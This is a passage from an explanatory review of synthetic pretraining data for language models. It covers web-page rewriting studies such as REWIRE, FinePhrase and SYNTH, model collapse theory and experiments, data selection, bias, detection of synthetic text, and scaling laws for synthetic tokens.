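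Some of Maini, Dorna and colleagues' smaller experiments are more informative. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them real text. When the other half repeated that text, the model scored 45.5 per cent. Replacing the repeats with plain summaries of the same pages raised the score to 46.7, close to the 47.1 from Cosmopedia. Much of the benefit of generated textbooks may therefore come from condensing information, which a model can do without knowing the subject. BeyondWeb reached 50.4, so rewriting must also help in other ways.

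Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Recycling the Web*, gave the generator a harder task. Their method, REWIRE, is designed to use pages that quality filters would discard. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model treats each page as a rough draft, identifies its purpose, then plans and writes a better version. A classifier then keeps the best tenth of the results.

One of their examples is a spam page of nearly random words, with the phrase "insert excel into onenote" scattered among them. The model turned it into a tutorial on three ways to put a spreadsheet into a OneNote page. The page contained no such instructions, so they came from what the model had learned in training, as the content of a generated textbook does. Another page, on surgery without blood transfusions, was clumsy but readable, and the model mostly reworded it.

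Adding the rewritten text raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average score on 22 tasks from 42.0 to 44.5, while doubling the supply of real web pages raised it only to 42.5. About 82 per cent of the rewritten documents came from pages that the usual filter would have thrown away.

### FinePhrase

By 2025 developers had many recipes for synthetic pretraining data, but they had tested them on different models against different baselines. In April 2026 Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues compared them under the same conditions in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, the study that produced the FinePhrase dataset. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. Half of the tokens came from real pages in FineWeb, a large web collection, that a classifier had rated as highly educational. The other half came from rewrites of such pages by a 1-billion-parameter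 Gemma model.

The table gives average scores on 12 benchmarks. They look low partly because guessing seems to count as roughly zero.

| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| **Half real, half rewritten as:** | |
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied questions and answers (Nemotron-CC) | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
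| Continuations of the page (BeyondWeb) | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites (REWIRE) | 13.72 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases (Nemotron-CC) | 13.14 |
| Summaries (BeyondWeb) | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style extracts (Nemotron-CC) | 11.81 |
| **Real text only:** | |
| DCLM, the best web corpus tested | 13.77 |
| The highly rated FineWeb pages | 11.82 |

The formats that beat DCLM all reorganise the page, most of them around questions or problems, whereas a paraphrase mostly restates it. If a page says that a ferry carries 40 cars and makes six trips a day, a Wikipedia-style version repeats those facts in better prose. A maths problem includes the question of how many cars the ferry can carry in a day and the working that leads to 240, so the student is also trained on an example of the facts being used. Niklaus and colleagues argue that structured formats help because they spell out reasoning and relationships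 that web pages leave implicit.

Another explanation is that these formats resemble the tests. With the study's best generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD, a reading test of questions about a passage, by 18.72 points over DCLM, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. Scores on two tests of everyday common sense fell, for example from 9.25 to 7.66 on HellaSwag. Nguyen and colleagues similarly found that Nemotron-CC's questions and answers were especially good at raising scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The FinePhrase results show that format matters a great deal for benchmark scores, but some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions rather than better general ability.

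The measured gain also depends on the baseline. DCLM is a different corpus from the FineWeb pages that the generator rewrote. Compared with those pages alone, even Wikipedia-style paraphrase gained 1.3 points. But when the researchers made tutorials from DCLM and mixed them with DCLM, the student scored 13.69, no better than with DCLM alone. They tried this only with tutorials, so maths problems or tables might still have helped.

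### What the real text contributed

Removing the real half of the data lowered the score for every format. The score fell from 14.30 to 12.32 for tutorials, from 14.45 to 13.12 for FAQs and from 14.83 to 13.74 for tables, but only from 15.31 to 15.20 for maths problems. The losses were mainly on tests of common sense and ordinary language, which suggests that web pages contain a variety of situations and phrasing that tutorials and FAQs leave out.

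The researchers also varied the quality of the real pages and of the pages they turned into tutorials:

| Pages rewritten as tutorials | Mixed with good real pages | Mixed with poor real pages |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 14.30 | 13.61 |
| Poor | 12.99 | 9.63 |

The table shows that good pages in either half prevented most of the damage, although Niklaus and colleagues emphasise the quality of the mixed-in text. It also supports REWIRE's idea of recycling discarded pages. Mixing good pages with poor ones rewritten as tutorials gave 12.99, compared with 11.82 for good pages alone.

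### How large the generator needs to be

REWIRE used a 70-billion-parameter generator because it relies on the model's knowledge and reasoning, but Nguyen and colleagues did not try a smaller one. Studies that compared sizes mostly found that gains stop much earlier:

| Study | What the generator wrote | Sizes compared (parameters) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niklaus and colleagues | Maths problems | 270 million to 27 billion | No steady gain above 1 billion |
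| Niklaus and colleagues | REWIRE's guided rewrites | 270 million, 1 billion, 4 billion | Still improving at 4 billion |
| Maini, Dorna and colleagues | Rephrased pages | 1, 3 and 8 billion | Small gain above 3 billion |
| Kang and colleagues | Rephrased pages, questions and answers | 3, 8 and 70 billion | No gain above 8 billion |

In the FinePhrase study, a small student model trained on maths problems from the 1-billion-parameter Gemma scored 15.31, against 14.76 with problems from the 27-billion-parameter version. A larger student, with 6.2 billion parameters, did not clearly benefit from a larger generator either. It scored highest with data from a 12-billion-parameter generator, but only 0.21 points higher than with the 1-billion-parameter model's data, which is within the normal variation between training runs. The 270-million-parameter generator was the worst for every size of student.

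Kang and colleagues put the threshold higher, at about 8 billion parameters. They used Llama models, measured validation loss instead of benchmark scores, and made at most a fifth of the training text synthetic, so the two thresholds are not directly comparable. Both studies still found no benefit from the largest models. In Kang and colleagues' test, plain rewrites from the 70-billion-parameter Llama were consistently worse than those from the 8-billion-parameter one.

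The best evidence for large generators comes from a different task. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) further trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions from memory about 265 documents, mostly fictional stories. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter generator with a 70-billion-parameter one improved results by 4.5 per cent on average when the generator wrote new documents about the originals, but by only 0.1 per cent when it wrote questions and answers. The method that gained most has the generator first devise its own strategies for rewriting a text, while simple rephrasing gained least.

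A larger generator thus seems to help when it must plan the text or choose what to include, as in REWIRE. A model with 1 to 8 billion parameters is enough for turning web pages into a fixed format. The maths format only partly fits this explanation, because writing a sound problem is not simple. But many of the problems were flawed, and the models trained on them evidently still learned. In a sample from SmolLM2, the small Hugging Face model that proved the best generator, only 68 per cent of the problems had complete solutions.

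The generator's training mattered more than its size. Data from SmolLM2 averaged 16.55 over the four new formats, while data from a Qwen model of the same size averaged 14.49. SmolLM2's training had included rewriting tasks, and its output was less repetitive. Maini, Dorna and colleagues likewise found that, of the four generators they compared, the one with the lowest benchmark scores produced the best training data.

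REWIRE took about 352,000 hours on NVIDIA H100 chips to generate 400 billion tokens, most of which its filter then discarded. FinePhrase used SmolLM2 to generate 486 billion tokens in about 14,700 hours. A student model trained on FinePhrase's tables, mixed with real pages, scored 17.18, 3.41 points above DCLM.

### SYNTH, a corpus grown from Wikipedia

FinePhrase students did best when their training data included real text, but the company PleIAs and its academic partners argue that a model can do without it. Their corpus, SYNTH, which they describe in *It's All Training* (September 2026), starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Volunteers had listed 50,000 of these as vital to an encyclopedia, and the developers added 8,698 on law, medicine and chemistry.

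One fine-tuned model writes about 100 queries for each passage, under randomly drawn constraints such as difficulty, language and type of user. A second model receives the query, the passage and the most similar passage from elsewhere in the collection, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. In a fifth of cases, the right response is to refuse, correct the user or express doubt. For example, if the user asks why a bridge opened in 1940 and the passage gives the date as 1932, the answer should point out the mistake. A model trained without such examples would learn to answer every question confidently. The dataset also includes arithmetic, creative writing and editing tasks, and totals almost 80 billion tokens.

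The developers trained a 600-million-parameter model on SYNTH and two identical models on real text, one on English Wikipedia and the other on educational PDFs. The SYNTH model beat both by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and by 11 to 14 on open-ended ones. It came within 4.7 points of Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B on the multiple-choice tests and within 0.7 on the open-ended ones, although Qwen had been trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

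An earlier release of SYNTH did badly in the FinePhrase study. It scored 10.03, below Cosmopedia's 10.33 and far below DCLM's 13.77. The later release may simply be better, but the tests also differ in ways that could account for much of the gap:

- **Format.** Niklaus and colleagues gave the student three examples and, for multiple-choice questions, checked which answer it considered the most probable continuation. That suits a model trained on ordinary text. SYNTH consists largely of queries, reasoning in a special notation, and answers. Its developers had models write out their answers, which the two web-trained models could not do properly until they had received extra training on conversations and exam questions.
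- **Length of training.** The FinePhrase students saw 21 billion tokens. The SYNTH model saw 158 billion.
- **Competition.** SYNTH's developers did not compare it with DCLM. Their Wikipedia model went through the same 9 billion tokens about 17 times, which makes it a weak opponent.

The extra training did not close the gap, so answer format does not fully explain SYNTH's lead over those two models. But SYNTH has not been shown to beat the best web text, and its small base of articles limits what a model can learn from it. The largest SYNTH model has 13 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion of them per token. When the developers asked it about 600 Wikipedia subjects outside the seed articles, it declined to answer 67 per cent of the time, and only 62 per cent of the checkable facts in its other answers were right. OLMoE, a web-trained model that uses about as many parameters per token,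 declined 7 per cent of the time, and 81 per cent of the checkable facts in its answers were right.

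## Model collapse, from 2023

A rewritten web page passes through a model once, but if models trained on such pages write the data for the next models, and so on, errors can build up with each generation. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) called this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They posted an early version of the paper in 2023, and its claim became widely known when *Nature* published the paper in July 2024. In early collapse, a model loses the rare cases in the original data. In late collapse, its output has little variety and hardly resembles that data.

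The researchers fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles called wikitext2. They then split the articles into 64-token blocks and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on these continuations and repeated the process for nine generations. One test prompt was about who designed English church towers. The model trained on real text continued with a muddled passage about Revival architecture. The fifth generation produced a long list of languages, and the ninth produced text about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

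The average results were less dramatic. Perplexity is roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. Fine-tuning on real articles cut it from 115 to 34. Perplexity rose again as successive models were trained on generated text, but it stayed well below 115. When every round included a random tenth of the original data, the models got only slightly worse.

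Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which probably made the loss of rare text worse. Beam search had already produced unusually regular text in the back-translation experiments.

### A bell curve refitted to its own samples

Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse to three kinds of error. The first is sampling error, where a finite sample misses part of the distribution, and it is enough to cause collapse on its own. The other two arise because a model may be unable to represent the distribution exactly, and training may not find the best version of the model.

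Suppose real data follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Draw n values, fit a new curve to them, draw n values from that curve, and repeat. The fitted variance is the average squared distance from the sample mean x̄:

s² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σ(xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

The first term on the right averages σ². The second averages σ²/n, which is the expected squared distance between the sample mean and the true mean. The expected variance is therefore (1 − 1/n)σ² after one round and (1 − 1/n)ᵗσ² after t rounds. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 rounds is about 37 per cent of the original.

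Statisticians often divide by n − 1 instead of n to remove this bias, and Shumailov and colleagues do so in their theorem. This keeps the expected variance constant, but in almost every run the variance still falls towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a 50 per cent rise followed by a 50 per cent fall leaves 75 per cent of the original. With n = 100, a typical run keeps about 36 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds, while a few runs in which the variance grows keep the average constant.

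Rare cases disappear first because a sample can miss them entirely. A fact found in one document in 1,000 has a 37 per cent chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 documents, and a model that only copies frequencies can't recover it. A fact found in one document in 100 is almost certain to appear in a sample of that size.

Sampling error matters much less with large samples. With n = 1 million, the curve keeps 99.99 per cent of its variance after 100 rounds, and pretraining uses trillions of tokens. But facts that appear only a few times would still be at risk, and more data does not remove the other two kinds of error.

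### Replacing old data or adding to it

The bell curve narrows because each round discards all earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) replied to the early version of the model collapse claim by arguing that training data accumulate in practice, since old web pages remain available when new ones appear.

They compared the two cases in a linear model. The true answers are y = x·w plus noise of variance σ², where x is a list of d numbers and w contains d unknown weights. The first model estimates w from T real examples. It then labels the same inputs, with fresh noise, for the next model. The first model's expected error is

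E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

If each round's labels replace the previous round's, every round adds E to the squared error, which reaches tE after t rounds. If the labels accumulate, those from round i make up 1/i of the data when they arrive. Their noise then moves the estimate only 1/i as far, which adds E/i² to the squared error. The total is E(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …), which never exceeds (π²/6)E, or about 1.64E.

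The researchers also considered a case in which developers discard the old data but generate an ever larger synthetic set, as large as the accumulated one. The terms are then about E/i, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's:

| Rounds | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulated |
|---|---|---|---|
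| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 1.64 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same pattern in language models of 9 to 125 million parameters, which they trained from scratch on TinyStories. Each model wrote a new set of stories as large as the original. Validation loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, and stayed level or fell when they were added. (TinyStories is itself synthetic, so the experiment is really about keeping the first generation of data.)

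Accumulation worked less well for one type of image model trained on faces. Its error still rose, though slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. Accumulation also takes a lot of computation, because the tenth model trains on ten times as much data as the first.

### "Strong" collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, replied that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse, and that even 1 per cent of synthetic data can cause it. Their result is about one round of training on a fixed mixture. A share p of the examples comes from a generator that uses the wrong weights, so its answers differ from the true ones by c² on average, after squaring. A linear model fitted to plenty of such data ends up between the two sets of weights, a fraction p of the way towards the wrong ones. With n examples, its error is about

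σ²d/n + p²c²

More data shrinks the first term but not the second, so the error stops falling at p²c². Giving the synthetic examples less weight lowers this floor but removes it only if their weight goes to zero.

The floor can be very low. If σ and c are both 1, a synthetic share of 1 per cent gives a floor of 0.0001, and the error from ordinary noise is larger than that until there are 10,000 examples per weight. With a share of 10 per cent, the floor is 0.01 and the two terms are equal at 100 examples per weight.

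The two theorems do not contradict each other, because they make different assumptions and define collapse differently:

| | Gerstgrasser and colleagues | Dohmatob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What grows | The number of generations | The amount of data, in a single round |
| Synthetic share | Rises towards 100 per cent | Stays fixed |
| Generator's error | Random, and smaller if each round has more data | A fixed gap that more data does not close |
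| Meaning of "collapse" | Error grows without limit | Error levels off above that of a model trained only on real data |
| Result with real data kept | No collapse | Collapse, unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing |

In practice, it therefore matters how much of a generator's error is systematic. Random errors partly cancel out in a large dataset, but a systematic error such as translationese appears in every document.

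Dohmatob and colleagues also define synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from the test data's. This definition includes a lot of human text and assumes that real data are always the better guide. Their result therefore does not conflict with the finding that half-synthetic mixtures beat web text in a single round of pretraining.

Their language experiments used a reproduction of TinyStories and small GPT-2 models. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected this improvement to plateau eventually, but they did not observe a plateau. When they trained only on synthetic text, deeper models did better than shallower ones below about 10 billion tokens and worse above about 30 billion.

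### A fast collapse caused by the software

Theory predicts gradual damage, but some experiments found heavily repeated phrases within a few generations. In September 2026, Liu and Han showed in *Break Step* that a sampling fault can cause this early repetition.

The generation software vLLM chooses each token by drawing a random number for every entry in the vocabulary and picking the entry with the highest ratio of probability to random number. If a researcher sets one random seed for a whole batch, every prompt gets the same numbers at each position, so vLLM tends to pick the same words in unrelated texts. Fine-tuning on those texts makes the words more likely, and if the next generation reuses the seed, the random numbers favor the same words again.

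Liu and Han trained StableLM-2-1.6B on 2,100 of its own texts per generation for three generations. When all prompts shared the same seed in every generation, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 0.98 to 0.15. The share ended at 0.95 when they changed the shared seed each generation, and above 0.99 when every prompt had its own seed. Seven models from five families lost diversity quickly with the repeated seed, but none did with separate seeds.

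Liu and Han found signs of the same fault in the published data from another team's collapse experiment with a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. In one round, three quarters of the entries were texts that each appeared 54 to 60 times. Liu and Han did not establish how much this affected that team's conclusions. The fault cannot explain the results of Shumailov and colleagues, who generated their text with beam search, which involves no random draws.

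With separate seeds, five of eight models drifted slowly, as theory predicts, but the other three became incoherent within three generations. By then, one was writing mostly brackets and other punctuation. The three incoherent models still repeated few phrases, so measuring diversity alone would not have revealed the problem.

### What selection adds

Most of these experiments train each model on the previous model's output with only light filtering, whereas developers usually select which outputs to use. If 20 per cent of a generator's answers are wrong, and a verifier rejects 90 per cent of the wrong answers and none of the right ones, only 2.4 per cent of the remaining answers are wrong. The verifier adds outside information, so the next model does not have to inherit all of the generator's mistakes. But checking for correctness does not protect variety, because a model can stop using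 a rare but valid method and still pass every test.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, separated the effect of selecting text from the effect of training on less of it. They ran Llama 2 and Mistral models with 7 billion parameters through ten generations of 50,000 passages each, fine-tuning the original model each time. They compared keeping all the passages, a random 70 per cent, and the 70 per cent that a larger model scored highest for answering questions, consistency and ease of summarising.

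One measure was how closely similarity in sentence structure followed similarity in meaning. Without a filter, it rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Only the scored filter sustained it. The early rise shows that some properties of text can improve before they get worse, so a test of two or three rounds may give misleadingly good results. The scorer was itself a language model, with 13 billion parameters, so part of the benefit may be a form of distillation.

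The idea that structure can survive repeated learning has some theoretical support. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* describes how successive generations of simple linear networks, trained on generated data, can settle on a structured dataset instead of degrading. The result does not yet cover nonlinear networks such as language models.

People also add information when they choose which generated texts to publish or which answers they prefer. But their choices move the data towards their own tastes, not necessarily back towards the original distribution.

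### Models that train on one another

On the web, a model's text can end up in the training data of its competitors. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026) represents this as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. Sources of real data and models that have stopped changing have no incoming arrows.

Suppose model A trains only on its own output, while model B trains on the output of A and of a fixed model. Model C trains only on the output of fixed models, and model D only on the output of C. A collapses because nothing corrects its drift. B collapses too, because it keeps learning A's errors along with the good data. C and D do not collapse, even though D never trains on real data, because their training data traces back to fixed models and none of it comes from a drifting model.

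Wu and colleagues prove the condition for linear regression and, with large samples, for a broader class of statistical models. Collapse here means doing much worse than a model trained on the same amount of real data. The case of B suggests that access to real text is not enough if a developer also keeps training on text from a source that is getting worse. But the theory does not include a selection step, whereas B's developer could filter out A's text or stop using it.

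### Social bias

If rare cases disappear first, repeated training should also strengthen stereotypes, since male nurses and female software engineers are rarer than female nurses and male software engineers. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested this with a 500-million-parameter Qwen model and 27,752 short biographies from 28 professions. The model wrote new versions of the biographies and trained on them for five rounds. The researchers then measured the gap between men and women in the model's accuracy at identifying a person's profession.

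When they kept training the same model on continuations of real openings, the gap score rose from 13.18 to 19.38. They conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of collapse appear. This run is weak evidence for that, because the model's score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, also fell from 42 to 32. Perplexity improved, but they measured it on each round's own training text, so the improvement may only mean the text had become more predictable.

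Better evidence comes from a version that restarted from the same model each round. After one round, the gap had risen to 17.51 and the MMLU score had not changed, but the gap was 14.15 after three rounds and 17.92 after five. In another version, where the model wrote whole biographies after seeing three examples, the gap peaked at 18.82 and returned to 13.45. By then the model's MMLU score was no better than guessing, so the smaller gap is little evidence that it had become fairer. These results make growing bias plausible, but they come from one very small model.

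### Finding synthetic text in a corpus

Keeping real data separate requires knowing which data are real. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, list watermarks among the ways to filter synthetic data. A watermark is a hidden statistical mark that a generator leaves in its text, so this method works only on text from generators that add one.

*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for statistical signs in a whole collection of documents. It measures the variety of the collection's vocabulary, how quickly its rare phrases thin out, and how much three small language models' scores for the predictability of each document differ. It then calculates how far these measurements are from those of text known to be written by humans.

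The early results are modest. In a test on collections made partly from repetitive, hand-written templates, a vocabulary measure alone ranked the collections by synthetic share more accurately than the combined score did (rank correlations of 0.969 and 0.930). Such crude text is easy to detect by vocabulary. The researchers did not test text produced over several generations.

Some human writing is naturally repetitive and can be flagged by mistake. A simple calibration meant to flag 5 per cent of clean collections flagged 21 per cent of those imitating legal, clinical or encyclopedic text. Setting the threshold on a separate clean sample reduced this to 4.4 per cent. Removing too much text is also harmful. In a very small experiment, recall of eight invented facts dropped once the researchers had deleted three quarters of the collection, because by then they were deleting the documents that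 contained the facts.

### Training in practice

There is no well-documented case of a commercial model collapsing as the OPT models did. Commercial models have continued to improve as generated text has spread across the web, although developers also filter their data, so this does not show that unfiltered web text is harmless. The usual training practices differ from pure replacement in ways that matter:

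| Practice | Closest theoretical case | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Web crawls that keep old pages | Accumulation | Old text remains, and people add new text |
| Real pages mixed with rewrites or translations | Strong collapse | The synthetic share is fixed and the generator's habits are systematic |
| Training on a model's own checked solutions | Replacement with selection | Each round's solutions replace the last, but a verifier rejects wrong ones |
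| Distillation from a fixed teacher | A chain from a stable source | The teacher does not change, so its errors do not compound |
| Using one model's outputs to fine-tune the next | Replacement or accumulation, with selection | The effect depends on what the selection rewards |

Xie and Hu describe collapse as generally irreversible. That is reasonable for a model that can learn only from its own output, but a developer with archived data or an older model can start again.

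OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a feedback loop in commercial models, caused by selection that rewarded the wrong thing. The company's models began to put goblins and gremlins into their metaphors, and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the word "goblin" became 175 per cent more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI traced the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but two thirds of the mentions of goblins. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets the company checked, the reward for that personality scored answers with such creatures higher than answers without them.

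The habit spread to answers without the personality, and OpenAI found many creature words in the model-written examples used to fine-tune GPT-5.5. OpenAI does not call this model collapse, and it is almost the reverse of losing rare cases, because training made a rare word common. The company retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI had to add an instruction against goblins to the prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

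## How gains change with more synthetic text, from 2024

Model collapse builds up over many generations of models. A developer about to train a single model more immediately needs to know whether the second trillion synthetic tokens will help as much as the first. In a 2024 review, Liu and colleagues called for scaling laws that could answer this question, and researchers have since fitted several.

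### How to read a scaling law

For a model of fixed size, the usual formula is

L(D) = B/D^β + E

L is the validation loss and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers fit the constants B, β and E to a series of training runs. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind, and B/D^β is the part of the loss that more data can remove.

Suppose D is in billions of tokens, and web text gives B = 1, β = 0.3 and E = 2.5. Since 10^0.3 is about 2, each tenfold increase in data halves the removable part. Adding synthetic text could change any of the three constants:

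| Tokens (billions) | Web text | Lower curve (B = 0.8) | Steeper curve (β = 0.4) | Higher floor (B = 0.5, E = 2.7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.30 | 3.50 | 3.20 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.95 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 2.70 | 2.66 | 2.83 |
| 1,000 | 2.63 | 2.60 | 2.56 | 2.76 |

Lowering the curve has the same effect as multiplying the data by a constant. With B = 0.8, the model needs slightly less than half as many tokens to reach any given loss. With a steeper curve, the saving grows with the budget. A higher floor is riskier because a developer who tested only at 1 billion tokens would choose the text in the last column, which gives the best result at that size but the worst at 100 billion.

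### Mixing synthetic text with plentiful web text

Kang and colleagues fitted such curves in the largest study of this kind, from October 2025. They trained more than 1,000 models with 100 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. The synthetic text was either generated textbooks or web pages rephrased in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers. They measured loss on real English text from 15 sources, including books, patents and medical abstracts:

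| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| Rephrased pages only | No better |
| One third rephrased pages | Same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large budgets |
| Textbooks only | Clearly worse |
| One third textbooks | Better after about 20 billion tokens |
| Two thirds textbooks | Worse |

Differences in word use partly explain why web and rephrased text worked best together. Every source lacked some words that were common in the test text, and the synthetic text had a slightly narrower vocabulary than the web text. But the web text alone did not give the best results, even though its word frequencies were closest to those of the test text, so other factors must also matter.

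The speed-up is large partly because Kang and colleagues used unfiltered web pages, which made the comparison easy. Rewriting messy pages in clear English partly substitutes for quality filtering. In the FinePhrase experiments, where the real pages had already passed a filter, the gains depended heavily on the format.

About 400 of the models were used to search for the best synthetic share. For Wikipedia-style text, the best share was about 30 per cent at every scale. For questions and answers, it fell from about 50 per cent in small runs towards 30 per cent in larger ones. For textbooks, it started below 5 per cent and rose with scale. The 30 per cent figure is approximate because the search tested no shares between 20 and 50 per cent.

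For models with 1 billion parameters, Kang and colleagues fitted the curve to runs of up to 100 billion tokens, and its predictions for 200 billion were off by 0.41 per cent on average. They then extrapolated their curves to 8 trillion tokens, a factor of 80, and separately to 400 billion parameters, a factor of more than 100. The extrapolation to 400 billion parameters suggests that larger models tolerate less synthetic text, and that rephrased pages alone would fall behind web text.

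They also estimated the floor E for each kind of data, and it was lower for every mixture than for web text alone. They present this as evidence against the claim that any synthetic text eventually does harm, but the evidence is weak because E describes an infinitely large model with infinite data.

Extrapolation has already failed in a related case. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fitted ordinary scaling curves to models of up to 1.2 billion parameters whose training data repeated the best web pages many times. The curves matched those models but predicted lower losses than larger models achieved. Rephrasing one page many times is also a kind of repetition, so curves for synthetic text could fail in the same way.

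Adding more synthetic text on a single subject eventually seems to stop helping. *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* (2025) reports that gains from generated mathematics text levelled off near 300 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach their peak, with an 8-billion-parameter model peaking at 1 trillion tokens and a 3-billion-parameter model at 4 trillion.

### Learning a small collection by heart

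Synthetic text can also supply new wordings of facts when real text is scarce, as with a company's manuals or the literature of a narrow field. A model may need to see a fact in hundreds of wordings before it can recall it, and a small collection often contains only one.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) used 265 articles and short books, totalling 1.3 million tokens. Its method, EntiGraph, has GPT-4 list the people, places and ideas in a document, then write about how each pair or group of three is related. Suppose one chapter of a novel says that the captain owes money to the doctor, and another that the doctor owns the ship. A text about the captain and the ship would include the fact that the captain owes money to the ship's owner, which the novel never states in one place.

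This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as in the source documents. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B on them and tested it on 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents, without access to them. Its accuracy rose from 39.5 to 56.2 per cent. GPT-4, which had generated the synthetic text, scored 51.3 per cent under the same conditions, so Llama's gain did not come only from what GPT-4 had already learned about the documents. Training on the original documents alone slightly lowered Llama's accuracy. Training on plain rephrasings raised it, but so slowly as the text increased that the researchers stopped at 38 million tokens.

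Accuracy rose log-linearly, meaning that each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. That is steady progress at a steeply rising price, and it cannot continue forever. Yang, Band and colleagues explain why with a simple model. If each new text covers a particular relation with probability a, the chance that t texts have covered it is

1 − (1 − a)^t

Some relations are easier to reach than others, so *a* differs between them. The sum of the curves grows quickly at first, then looks log-linear for a long stretch, then plateaus. It plateaus once the generated text states everything that follows from the documents, because the method rearranges knowledge without adding any.

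In March 2026 Han and colleagues tested four methods on the same documents, with up to 700 million tokens: question-and-answer pairs, rephrasing, EntiGraph, and Active Reading, in which the generator devises its own ways of rewriting a text. Each method reached a similar plateau when used alone. The best result was still 4.6 per cent below that of retrieval, the standard alternative, in which software finds relevant passages and puts them in the prompt.

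Combining question-and-answer pairs with Active Reading documents in equal amounts removed the plateau within the range tested. Accuracy kept rising log-linearly up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0 per cent, a relative improvement of 2.6 per cent over retrieval. Combining three kinds of document did almost nothing, so variety alone does not explain the gain. Han and colleagues suggest that documents supply facts while questions give practice in recalling them. In support, they found that questions about medical records also helped the model learn from documents about the stories, though questions about the stories helped more.

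They also had the generator focus each document on a particular question, which spread the text over more topics and raised the lead over retrieval to 4.4 per cent. They estimate that a 14-billion-parameter student needs 102 times as much synthetic text as original text to match retrieval, and that a 1.7-billion-parameter student needs 813 times as much. Both figures come from extending curves fitted to smaller amounts.

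### Stretching a scarce web corpus

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, considered a future in which developers have far more computing power than text. They tried to train the best possible 300-million-parameter model with 200 million tokens of real web text and as much computation as would help. Without synthetic data, they repeated the real text until further passes made the model worse, which gave a loss of 3.55.

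Adding 32 rephrasings of every document lowered the loss to 3.41. Without them, the model would have needed an estimated 1.48 times as much real text to do this well. The rephrasings came to about 3.7 billion tokens but had the same effect as only about 96 million more real ones, so it took nearly 40 synthetic tokens to match each real token. By then, the loss had almost stopped falling.

The researchers then changed how they arranged the text. Usually a program shuffles all the rephrasings together, so the student never learns which ones belong to the same page. Placing each page's rephrasings one after another, with the original at the end, raised the figure from 1.48 to 1.64. A related method raised it to 1.80 by cutting the original page into pieces and having the generator write passages between them that explain how each piece leads to the next. Both methods produce documents longer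 than the 4,096 tokens the student can read at once, and both showed less sign of levelling off than plain rephrasing. This seems to be mainly because the student could train for about five times as many steps before overfitting.

The generator was Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on trillions of tokens, so some of the gain may come from distillation. Kim, Kotha and colleagues reply that a student model five times larger, and so closer to the generator in ability, gained more from the synthetic text, whereas distillation would predict a smaller gain.

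*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, July 2026) seems to point the other way. It counts each paraphrased token as a fraction η of a real token, so D real tokens and D′ paraphrased ones count as D + ηD′ real tokens. The value of η falls as paraphrases accumulate, and their total contribution has a ceiling. At 20 real tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, the paper's fitted constants put that ceiling at about 18 times the real data for a 50-million-parameter model, 0.7 times for 600 million, and 0.03 times for 7 billion. The paper concludes that paraphrasing is ineffective for models with 7 billion or more parameters.

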